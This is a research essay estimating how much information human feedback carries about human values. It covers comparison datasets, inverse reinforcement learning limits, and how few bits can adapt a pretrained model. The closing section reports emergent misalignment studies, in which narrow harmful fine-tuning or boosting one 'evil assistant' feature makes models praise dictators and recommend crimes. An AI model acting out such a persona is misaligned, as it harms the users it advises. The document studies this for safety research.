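Other collections of human feedback are smaller. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in five countries. Public releases from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers, include sets of about 55,000 and 100,000 votes. Together, these two sets carry at most 19 kilobytes of information.

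### Other ways to give feedback

Offering more options raises the amount of information a choice can carry, up to two bits for a choice among four outputs, as in Community Alignment. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way choices, compared with 25% by chance. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the other options, each choice carried between 0.40 and 0.83 bits, about twice as much as a choice between two. Hired labellers agreed with the researchers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

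Ratings add a little more. Meta's labellers chose the better of two responses, then rated how much better it was on a four-point scale. That gives eight possible answers, so each comparison carries at most three bits. InstructGPT's labellers rated overall quality from 1 to 7, which carries up to 2.8 bits. They also answered 11 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response contained sexual content. If 1% of responses contain it, the answer carries 0.08 bits on average.

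People can convey much more by writing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training text contains about 3 bits of information per token. A token averages around four characters in English, so one bit per character is a reasonable round figure. Replacing one word in a 200-word answer can convey up to about 21 bits if the new word could be any of 10,000, because the correction shows both where the mistake was and what should replace it.

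A demonstration is a response written entirely by a person. One that is 1,000 characters long carries about 1,000 bits, as much as 2,700 to 6,300 comparisons. Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations, which would hold 3.4 megabytes at that length, more than 50 times as much as its comparisons. Meta then stopped collecting demonstrations and shifted its effort towards comparisons, because its model's own responses were often as good as the handwritten ones. Only a few of the bits in a demonstration concern what makes one response better than another, since most concern its subject and wording.

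Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a score, usually supplies far less information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts one bit per attempt. A run with 32 attempts at each of 10,000 maths problems therefore supplies 320,000 bits, and the 5.3 million attempts that trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero supply about 0.66 megabytes. Thinking Machines found that a model learned just as well from these scores when training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, as few as 3 million for a model with 8 billion. This is consistent with the scores carrying little information, but doesn't measure how much they carry.

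Hernandez (2025) collects researchers' replies to the claim of one bit per episode. Rishabh Agarwal argues that a success that happens once in a million attempts should change a model more than one that happens once in ten. The rare success carries 20 bits and the common one 3.3. But when only one attempt in a million succeeds, the average attempt carries only about 0.00002 bits, because nearly every attempt fails predictably. Susan Zhang's point matters more for human feedback. She attributes the limit to giving a single score at the end, and says that scoring the intermediate steps can supply far more information.

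The number of episodes is also a poor measure of how much people contributed. A reward model trained on a million comparisons can score a billion outputs, but those scores are labels made by a machine too.

Companies also write down how their models should behave, as Anthropic does for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, gives the length of the January 2026 edition as over 35,000 tokens, or roughly 140,000 characters. At one bit per character, this is about 18 kilobytes, as much information as 380,000 to 880,000 comparisons. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar document, the company's formal framework for model behaviour. At the same rate, every 10,000 words of such a document carry about 7.5 kilobytes. Like Frankena's list, these documents assume a reader who already understands English.

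### The most one person could express

People's own speed limits all of these methods. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), Zheng and Meister's survey of human behaviour, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, found that typing, movement, perception and memory all proceed at around 10 bits per second. This rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second. For typing, it is characters per second multiplied by the information in each character, which comes to about 10 bits per second for someone who types 120 words a minute. How hard the person presses the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

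Someone who expressed 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day over 80 years would produce about 1.7 × 10^10 bits, or 2 gigabytes. This is an upper limit on what one person could express, by any method, about their values and everything else. K(V), the Kolmogorov complexity of human values, could be larger, because a person may have preferences about situations that never come up.

Comparisons use very little of this capacity. The Skywork annotators needed between ten seconds and five minutes for each pair, so even a perfect answer supplied at most 0.1 bits per second. At 10 bits per second, a person could express 10^8 bytes in just under four years of waking hours. Expressing the same amount through ten-second comparisons that carry 0.37 bits each would take more than 1,000 years.

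### Comparing the feedback with the size of V

Dearnaley estimates that parents learn 100 megabytes (10^8 bytes) of information about raising children, which is one of the lower guesses for the size of human values. A million comparisons carry 20 to 46 kilobytes, about 2,000 to 5,000 times less. The table also gives a target of 1.5 megabytes, Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of what an adult has learned about English, in case values are closer to that size.

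| Human feedback | Information | How many times smaller than 100 MB | How many times smaller than 1.5 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million comparisons | 20–46 KB | 2,200–5,000 | 33–76 |
| *Llama 2*, Meta's own comparisons | 28–65 KB | 1,500–3,600 | 23–53 |
| Community Alignment, 233,319 choices among four | 12–24 KB | 4,100–8,700 | 62–130 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 500,000 human-checked pairs | 10–23 KB | 4,400–10,000 | 66–150 |
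| WorldPM, 15 million pairs from votes | 0.3–0.7 MB | 150–340 | 2.2–5 |

These figures are generous, because they assume that the learner could not have predicted any of the answers and that no two questions overlap. The Community Alignment row also uses the error rate from the 2019 study. Even if people had labelled all 40 million Skywork pairs, the total would be 0.8 to 1.8 megabytes, which is around the smaller target but at least 55 times smaller than the larger one.

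Feedback on this scale cannot determine an arbitrary V of 100 megabytes. Suppose V consists of 8 × 10^8 independent yes-or-no facts, and the learner initially considers both answers to each equally likely. Rate-distortion theory implies that after a million comparisons at 0.37 bits each, any learning method can get at most 51.3% of the facts right on average, compared with 50% by guessing. If V has only 1.5 megabytes of such facts, the limit is about 60%.

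Collecting more comparisons would help, and could be affordable. Supplying 100 megabytes would take 2.2 to 5 billion of them. At Liu and colleagues' estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per human-labelled pair, they would cost $220 million to $3.5 billion. It would be much harder to find billions of questions that don't overlap, that the learner can't already answer, and that concern what people value. In the Skywork data, over 70% of the questions seek information or help with code.

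A learner with a good prior may still succeed. The calculation treats every possible V of a given length as equally likely, whereas a model trained on human writing starts out assigning some a higher probability than others. If its training leaves a million equally likely candidates, 55 to 126 well-chosen comparisons carry the 20 bits it still needs.

Practical results also show that a little feedback can have a large effect. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Beren, 2026) calls the success of reinforcement learning in language models puzzling because a model may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens before it receives one score. In the Skywork project, eight rounds of data selection guided by human labels raised the average benchmark score to 83, while the same process without human guidance reached about 74. The human labels added at most a few tens of kilobytes,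 so most of the knowledge must have come from the models.

Those benchmarks mainly test chat, code, maths and safety, where a model's existing knowledge is most likely to help. As Wang and colleagues trained on more votes, their models got steadily better at detecting flawed answers, and the larger models also improved on questions with a correct answer. They found no such trend for subjective preferences, and attribute this partly to tests that favour a particular style, such as longer answers. Nobody has measured K(V|y), the length of the part of V that the learner does not already know, which is the quantity to compare with the 20 to 46 kilobytes from a million comparisons.

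## Why behaviour and simplicity do not single out the values

Agreement between labellers does not show whether they are usually right. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed 73% of the time, which suggested that each picked the worse summary about 16% of the time. But an error rate of 84% would produce the same agreement, because (1 − p)² + p² has the same value for p and 1 − p. An answer carries 0.37 bits of information in both cases. A learner that assumed the wrong one of these rates would learn the reverse of what people value but still predict their answers correctly.

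Nobody believes the 84% figure, but the answers themselves don't give a reason to reject it. With enough feedback, a learner can predict people's judgements about as well as possible, but to get from the judging process J to the values V, it also has to know which judgements are mistakes.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what someone wants from what they do. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. The policy comes from a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. R represents the person's values, so it corresponds to V, and p represents their skill, biases and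 mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the learner already knows π completely. It can predict what the person will do in every situation, so watching for longer would teach it nothing. It only has to split π into p and R.

Suppose a strong chess player beats everyone else but always loses to her daughter by giving away her queen. At least five pairs of values and decision procedure fit her behaviour.

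| What she wants (R) | How she plans (p) | What a machine serving R would do |
|---|---|---|
| To win every game | Well, except that she blunders against her daughter | Help her beat everyone, including her daughter |
| To beat everyone else and lose to her daughter | Perfectly | Help her lose to her daughter |
| To lose to everyone else and beat her daughter | She always does the opposite of what she wants | Help her lose to everyone except her daughter |
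| To play exactly the moves she plays | Perfectly | Help her repeat her usual moves |
| Nothing | She makes her usual moves whatever she wants | Have no reason to help |

The first two pairs contain the same exception for the daughter and produce the same moves. One pair puts the exception in the planner, which makes it a mistake, and the other puts it in the reward, which makes it a kindness.

Every possible reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because a planner can output π whatever the reward is. Without assumptions about the planner, her behaviour therefore gives the learner no information about R. Mindermann and Armstrong use a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how large a machine's regret could be as a result, where regret is the difference between the most value the machine could have achieved and the value it did achieve. Whatever the machine does, its regret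 under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

The same ambiguity arises when something changes a person's behaviour. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until an outside observer presses a switch, then presses a different button. The agent may want to follow the switch, or it may want to press the first button while the switch interferes with that. A machine has to make a similar choice between explanations when an advertisement changes what people buy. If it assumes people want whatever they end up buying, it can satisfy them by manipulating them.

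### Why the simplest pair may be the wrong one

Results like these usually stop being a problem once the learner prefers simple hypotheses. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this does not happen here, because three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, are nearly as short as any compatible pair can be:

- An indifferent planner, which outputs π whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero for everything.
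- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the greedy planner's reward multiplied by −1.

The proof starts with the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair. Adding an instruction to apply the pair's planner to its reward gives π. A second instruction then builds one of the degenerate pairs from π, for instance by writing a reward function that checks whether an action matches π. These instructions are the same for every person, so they add at most a constant c bits to the program. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

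A similar argument applies to any pair (p, R) and its reversal. Let −R be the reward R multiplied by −1, and let −p be the planner that reverses the reward it receives and then plans as p would. The two reversals cancel, so (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R). A short instruction converts either pair into the other, so the lengths of their shortest descriptions differ by at most c.

More data cannot help, since all compatible pairs assign the same probability to any given action. If one pair starts with eight times the weight of another, it still has eight times the weight after a trillion observations. The earlier limits on a learner's mistakes do not help either, because they apply only to wrong predictions.

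The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, meaning one in which c is small. A language with the correct pair built in would avoid the result, but its designer would have to know the correct pair first. Penalising running time, as in Levin's measure, does not remove the problem, because the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as π itself. Penalising only one half of the pair does not help either, because a penalty on the reward's length favours the indifferent planner with its zero reward, and a penalty on the planner's length favours the greedy planner.

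### Is the correct pair longer?

The theorem alone does not prove that simplicity fails to single out the correct pair, because a degenerate pair can be within c bits of the shortest pair without being the shortest. Critics point out that the correct pair might itself be the shortest way to generate π. Each degenerate pair would then consist of the correct pair plus some extra instructions. If those instructions took 20 bits, a universal prior would give the correct pair about a million times as much weight as each degenerate pair.

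Reversed pairs are harder to dismiss in this way. "Keep as many pieces as possible" and "lose as many pieces as possible, but always do the opposite of what you want" need programs of almost the same length, because one picks the highest score and the other the lowest. A difference of one or two bits would leave the learner with a substantial probability of getting every value backwards.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that any pair people would consider reasonable is probably longer than the degenerate ones. Such a pair determines both what a person does and how far each action falls short of the best one, so it contains a detailed account of human bias. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to determine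 how much of each price is due to the person liking the product and how much is due to the irrelevant number. The degenerate pairs contain no such account. The indifferent and greedy pairs, for example, imply that nobody ever makes a mistake.

Mindermann and Armstrong present this as a conjecture, and the step from more information to a longer program is open to question. The shortest program for a table of planetary positions might contain the law of gravity, which the table does not state. The length of that program is still, by definition, the table's complexity. In the same way, the shortest program for π might already compute a person's values and biases on the way to their actions. Mindermann and Armstrong's other evidence is that philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple rule for separating values from errors, but this is only weak evidence because a short rule can be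 very hard to find.

Critics also say the argument proves too much, since it seems to apply to physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and a degenerate division is always available, such as a law that lists everything that happens, yet most people still trust simplicity in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use to predict. Two compatible pairs also make the same predictions, but a machine that acts on R may help the chess player win under one pair and lose under the other. Physicists can also test a proposed law with new experiments, whereas π already includes what the person would do in every possible experiment.

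The conjecture also seems likely to be true because a brain may not contain separate parts for wanting and planning. The shortest program for a person's behaviour would then describe habits, appetites and social instincts, and somebody would have to decide which of these count as values. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, and only when others are watching. "He wants to look generous" is a shorter explanation than one that combines real concern with forgetfulness, procrastination and poor judgement. The shorter explanation may be correct, but we can't tell from its length whether a machine should help him look generous or help the poor.

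### What remains unclear when the learner knows the planner

Most research on inverse reinforcement learning avoids these problems by assuming a particular planner. Even then, the data do not determine R completely. For several kinds of feedback, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions cannot be told apart, even with unlimited data, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

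One standard assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions more often, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in value. In that case, two kinds of change to R leave behaviour exactly the same. Potential shaping pays a bonus Φ for arriving in a state and takes it back on leaving:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where action a leads from state s to state s′ and γ is the discount applied to each later step. Over a whole course of action, the bonuses cancel except for an amount that depends on the starting state, so they do not affect any choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to econometrics as well as machine learning.

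The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose a drug cures half of the patients who take it. A reward of 10 for a cure and 0 for continued illness averages 5, but so does a reward of 0 for a cure and 10 for continued illness. A learner that can infer only the average cannot tell these rewards apart, though the difference doesn't matter for this drug. But if a better drug cures 90% of patients, the averages become 9 and 1, and a machine with the wrong reward would avoid the better drug. Skalse and colleagues prove that where actions have different outcome probabilities in a new environment, a reward that fits all the old data can have any average value there. This result requires that rewards can vary with the outcome of an action as well as the action itself.

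Watching people in several environments can solve this problem. If the learner also saw people choose between drugs with different cure rates, it could tell that they want to be cured. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a reward learned from sufficiently varied environments works in new ones, even if the learner never fully identifies R. Variety is much less useful when the planner is unknown, because the reversed pair would still predict every move the chess player made against a thousand new opponents.

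Skalse and colleagues also show that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C. If they never make mistakes, their answers reveal only this order, so the learner cannot tell whether they would prefer B to a coin toss between A and C. Now suppose they follow the Boltzmann rule and choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 98% of the time. The difference in value between B and C must be about four times the difference between A and B, so they would prefer B to the coin toss. Each noisy answer carries less information, but many answers together show how strong the preferences are. This works only if the assumed formula for the noise is correct.

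Errors in such assumptions can be serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined which errors still let a learner rank all policies correctly. A learner that assumes people act optimally can tolerate essentially no error, and one that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong only about how noisy people are. Even a small error about how people discount the future can lead to a very large error in R. Someone who saves little for retirement may not care about old age, or may care about it but be impatient, and the learner's assumed discount rate determines which explanation it accepts. Skalse and Abate note that most methods assume a constant discount rate, although behavioural research suggests that people's discount rates fall for more distant rewards. They also cite experiments in which more accurate models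 of behaviour reduced the error in R, so a better understanding of psychology should help.

### Evidence from outside the choices

If the chess player is asked what she wants, her answers are also behaviour, so π includes them and every pair in the table can account for them. They count as evidence about R only if the learner assumes something about when people tell the truth. *Normative assumptions* defines normative assumptions as those that distinguish between pairs that produce the same policy, and gives "stated regret is accurate" as an example. With such an assumption, simplicity becomes useful again. A planner that is rational in some situations and perverse in others takes longer to describe, so consistent statements and actions favour the ordinary explanation.

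The assumption can still give the wrong answer. A mother who loses on purpose will probably tell her daughter that she didn't see the move coming. If the learner takes her regret at face value, it will conclude that she wanted to win. People would know to trust what she tells a friend afterwards instead, but to do the same, the learner would need a more detailed assumption about when people are honest.

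Researchers could also observe people in tasks where the goal is already known. They might pay the chess player to win and learn her planner from the mistakes she still makes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses methods that learn how people behave from examples with known rewards, and notes that methods based on behaviour alone need strong assumptions about the link between rewards and behaviour. Known rewards make the problem much easier, but researchers must still assume that she wants the money more than she wants to please her daughter, and that she plans the same way when nobody is paying her.

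We could also assume that people get better at achieving what they want. If the chess player were losing her queen by accident, we would expect her to lose it less often as she gained experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a learner that watches someone who is still learning to act well. They assume either that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero or that the person approaches Boltzmann rationality, and they prove guarantees for some methods and impossibility results for others. Assuming that people improve is more realistic than assuming that they are already nearly optimal. But people keep some bad habits all their lives, and a learner that assumed improvement might conclude that they want to keep them.

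Evolution gives only limited help in identifying human values. Natural selection would presumably have eliminated animals that ignored their goals or always did the opposite of what they wanted, which counts against indifferent and reversed planners. But a learner that simply favours planners that are good at achieving goals would rank a perfect planner highest, and a perfect planner fits human behaviour only if people want every mistake they make. Assuming that people want whatever helped their ancestors reproduce would avoid this problem, but Mindermann and Armstrong consider that assumption certainly false.

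The last source of evidence is the brain. *Learning human preferences* distinguishes black-box knowledge, of only what an agent does in each situation, from white-box knowledge of its internal workings. If the chess player's brain activity shows that she found the winning move and then rejected it, she is probably losing on purpose. But someone still has to decide which brain processes count as wanting something.

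### The bits that behaviour cannot supply

The normative assumption corresponds to the last term in K(V) ≤ K(J) + K(V|J). A learner can learn all of J from behaviour, but not the rule for deriving V from J. It cannot learn that rule from the comparisons that AI companies collect either. Training a reward model on these comparisons assumes that people usually prefer the better output, and the designers supply that assumption.

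The rule may be short. A single bit can choose between a pair and its reversal. A few bits can exclude the three degenerate pairs, but many similar ones remain, such as a pair that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a learner given a small set of assumptions can infer the rest from data. People often agree about when someone else has made a mistake, which is encouraging. Mindermann and Armstrong take this agreement to mean that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

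But people do not always agree. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour systematically differently. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can change what people say about their own values. If no fact settles which answer is right, someone has to supply the missing bits by deciding whose judgement to follow, and when.

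The assumption could be much longer if it had to cover each bias separately. Suppose there are 200 biases, each with a different strength in 100 kinds of situation, and each strength takes 10 bits to specify. The total is 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, which is about as much information as 540,000 comparisons provide at 0.37 bits each. People could supply some of this information by saying which of their choices were mistakes, but the learner would first need a reason to treat these reports as accurate.

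## How much a model trained on human text already knows

People often explain which choices they regret and which they blame in others, and language models learn from text full of these explanations. A learner that starts from such a model may already hold much of the information that comparisons supply slowly. Now y is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and K(V|y) is the length of the shortest program for human values that takes those weights as input. If the model already represents what people value, feedback only has to select that knowledge from everything else in the weights.

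Compression gives a theoretical reason to expect a trained model to be useful here. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and the penalty for each prediction is −log2 of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025) points out that the sum of these penalties is the length of a compressed file. A sender and a receiver who both update the same predictor after every item can transmit the whole sequence in that many bits. Training that lowers the penalty therefore finds shorter descriptions of the text, and any regularity in how people judge things helps to shorten them. However, the paper's experiments used small artificial tasks such as fitting curves, so they don't show how much a model learns about values.

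### Complexity relative to a language model

No procedure computes K(V|y), for the same reason that none computes K. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, gets around this by replacing the universal computer in the definition with the language model itself. A program is then a string of bits that fixes the model's random choices as it writes. The complexity of a text z after a prompt p is the length of the shortest string that forces the model M to write z, and it is almost exactly

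K_M(z|p) ≈ −log2 P_M(z|p),

where P_M(z|p) is the probability that M writes z after p. The true length is never below this figure and always less than two bits above it. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute the right-hand side by adding up one term per token.

The value of a prompt is the number of bits it saves:

Val(p; z) = log2 ( P_M(z|p) / P_M(z) ).

A prompt worth ten bits makes the model about 1,000 times as likely to write z.

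To apply this to values, let z be the list of correct verdicts on 1,000 comparisons. If the model gives each correct verdict a probability of 80%, z has a complexity of 322 bits instead of 1,000. A prompt that raises the probability to 90% reduces this to 152 bits, so the prompt saves 170 bits.

Up to a constant, the model-relative figure is an upper bound on the ordinary conditional complexity, because a program can use the model to decode the string, but it can be far higher. If a model reliably picks the worse output and gives each correct verdict a probability of only 1%, the list has a model-relative complexity of 6,644 bits, more than it would take to write the verdicts out. If the model obeys an instruction to reverse every answer, the figure drops to about 15 bits, so a prompt of a few words has a value of more than 6,600 bits. Pass notes that very short prompts can have very large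 values, and that a misleading prompt can have a negative one.

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a prompt may help by making that reasoning shorter. Pass charges for the reasoning much as Levin's measure charges for running time. For one sampled chain of reasoning H, the complexity is

min over t of { −log2 P_M(z | p, first t tokens of H) + log2 κ(t) },

where κ(t) is the cost of an attempt that uses t tokens of reasoning. Pass takes the median over many sampled chains, and the value of a prompt is the difference between the medians without it and with it. If a prompt is worth b bits in this sense, reproducing z without it typically costs 2^b times as much.

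Pass tried this on 12 school maths problems with a small reasoning model, sampling 64 chains of reasoning with the first step of the solution as a hint and 64 without it. On six problems, the hint had a positive value at all three points Pass compared on the distribution. Yet on five of those six, it made the right answer less likely when the model had to answer immediately, so it helped only by reducing the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Twelve problems are too few to generalise from, but a model's immediate answer can evidently understate what it is able to work out.

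The measure applies to one exact text, z, so it depends on someone choosing the right one. Pass shows that padding z with random characters and including the same characters in the prompt gives the prompt a huge value, although it contributes nothing of interest. When z records human values, people must also decide which of their judgements are mistakes before they can write down the correct verdicts, so z contains that normative assumption before anything is measured.

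### How few bits can adapt a trained model

Researchers can measure something close to K(V|y) for tasks with an answer key. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did this by letting the programs in their definition of task complexity use a model's weights. They then searched for short programs that perform the task. Some contain a compressed prompt, some contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them, and others contain a small set of extra weights. The length of any program that works is an upper bound on the task's complexity given the model.

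Some of these programs are very short. On GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, the pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale. The knowledge came from pretraining. When the smaller model had random weights, no program the researchers found raised its maths score above 1.1%, compared with 67.6% when it had pretrained weights.

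These experiments make an older idea precise. "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and later training mainly teaches it which style of response to use. The project turned a pretrained model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 example responses. Those examples still contain a fair amount of information. If each is 1,000 characters long, at about one bit per character, they hold about 125 kilobytes, more than all the comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2.

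Critics of the hypothesis reply that scores keep rising as training continues well beyond a few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this, and their own figures show how long a program the further gains can require. One small pretrained model reached its best maths score only with a program of 5 × 10^10 bits, or about 6 gigabytes. After the developers' usual further training, programs longer than about 10^4 bits made little difference to the score, though that training had included material from the same tests. A short program is therefore enough for a good score, but the last few points may require one a million times longer, and those are the points that matter if values are fragile.

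Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the change to the model further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method adds a combination of fixed random matrices to the model's weights, and training adjusts only the matrices' multipliers. With 13 multipliers (26 bytes, or 208 bits, in total), a model with about 7 billion weights rose from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. With 120, it reached 95%.

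Explaining arithmetic takes more than 208 bits, so the ability must already have been in the weights. Morris and colleagues mention that this family of models may have been pretrained on similar problems. Models from the Llama family needed larger changes. The training method also mattered. When the researchers trained the model to imitate written solutions instead of rewarding correct answers, 13 multipliers got it to only 83%. They suggest that imitation makes a model store irrelevant details of the solutions, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

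The length of the change is a poor guide to the feedback needed to find it. Three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each make 90,000 scored attempts, more than 400 for each of the 208 bits in the 13 multipliers. In principle, 208 well-chosen yes-or-no questions could identify one setting out of 2^208, but nobody knew which questions to ask, and a score for a whole attempt gives little information about any one multiplier. Likewise, K(V|y) could be a few hundred bits, yet finding those bits could take a great deal of feedback.

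### Compressing preferences into a few sentences

Two projects have tried to compress preferences in a similar way. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) looked for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce people's choices between pairs of responses. A model proposes principles that might explain each choice, such as preferring the more polite response. The method then groups similar proposals, tests one from each group against the data, and keeps the principles, usually five, that reproduce the most choices.

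In the main test, the researchers derived principles from 65 comparisons and tried them on 65 others. They also repeated the experiment with every label reversed, to see whether principles could make a model predict the opposite of what people usually prefer.

| Model acting as judge | Principles | Agreement with people's choices | Agreement with reversed choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 73% | 27% |
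| GPT-4o | Derived from the data | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | None | 65% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Derived from the data | 67% | 39% |

With the original labels, the principles did not help GPT-4o, because it already agreed with people about as often as the labellers in the summarisation project had agreed with each other. With the reversed labels, five principles of 80 characters each, or about 400 bits in total, raised the same model's agreement from 27% to 66%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few such principles may bring out an "opposite persona" that contradicts the model's usual preferences even where no principle applies.

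The principles summarise the judging process J, including its mistakes. In half the runs with the original labels, the list contained a principle that favoured wordy or redundant responses. Findeis and colleagues doubt that anyone consciously applied it, and stress that quite different lists can fit the same data equally well. A short list that predicts people's choices could therefore describe V poorly.

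In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 70 comparisons to produce about 60 written criteria, grouped under five headings. An 8-billion-parameter model that used these criteria scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, a test of how well a judge picks the better response. A Skywork reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences.

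Other results in the same paper weaken that conclusion. The judge scored 74.4% with no criteria, so the 70 comparisons account for at most 6.5 points. A general prompt that people had written for a different test raised its score to 78.9% without any of the 70 comparisons. Another Skywork model, built on a different 8-billion-parameter base, reached 86.5%, so the 60 criteria leave out something that a judge can learn from more data. Seventy labels carry at most 70 bits, so nearly everything in the written criteria must have come from the model that wrote them and from the responses it was comparing. This is good evidence that the model has extensive knowledge of ordinary preferences. It is weaker evidence about V, because these tests consist of chat, maths, code and routine safety questions.

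### Where the other bits come from

A pointer is a short description that picks out values by referring to something that already contains them. It works only if the model's weights already distinguish human values from the alternatives, and the information needed to do that must come from somewhere. Pretraining therefore changes who supplies the bits and how much effort that takes, but it does not get around any lower limit on their total number.

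At three bits per token, a training set of 30 trillion tokens holds about 9 × 10^13 bits, or 11 terabytes, which is more than a model can store. Collecting that much information through comparisons, at 0.37 bits each, would take about 30,000 comparisons from every person alive, whereas people had already written the text for their own reasons. Most of the text has little to do with values, but if even one part in 100,000 did, that part would hold 9 × 10^8 bits, slightly more than Dearnaley's estimate of what parents learn about raising children.

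### Directions that select a concept

Small changes to a model can have large effects on its behavior. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment, and its rate depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

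Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside four open models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, to find which features had become more active. Finally, they took models fine-tuned on good advice and strengthened one feature at a time.

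In Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, strengthening a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, well above the rate that harmful fine-tuning had produced. The feature normally responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. It comes from an autoencoder with about 262,000 features, so identifying it takes 18 bits, plus a few more to say how strongly to apply it. About a fifth of the features that researchers selected by meaning caused some misalignment when strengthened, whereas features picked at random almost never did. In another model, weakening one feature cut misaligned answers to nearly 1%.

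Nadaf found a comparable structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed identical responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in its internal activity lay mostly in a few directions out of 5,120, and these overlapped across four unrelated subjects 657 times as much as random directions would. When Nadaf blocked these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model produced rates of up to 45.4%. But the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have prevented the harmful learning altogether, not just its spread to other behaviour.

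If a few directions control how good or bad a model's conduct is, values may be simple too. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that a machine can learn people's values only if those values depend on a small number of dimensions. Using a standard formula for learning from demonstrations, it estimates that a machine would need at least 20 billion demonstrations to learn values that depend on 1,000 features over a long horizon, and about 200 times fewer if they depend on ten. A commenter cites emergent misalignment as further evidence that values have few dimensions.

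Another commenter objects that a direction in a model does not describe goodness. A model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single number. The number works inside the model because the rest of the weights already contain the concept.

The objection is correct, and the first commenter largely accepts it in reply. The argument then supports only an upper bound, since models with 8 billion parameters contain some workable idea of goodness along with everything else in them. At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up 8 gigabytes, or 6.4 × 10^10 bits. That is close to Dearnaley's figure for simulating whole societies and much higher than the lower estimates. The commenter also guesses that fewer than ten directions would account for most of the variation in how people rank actions.

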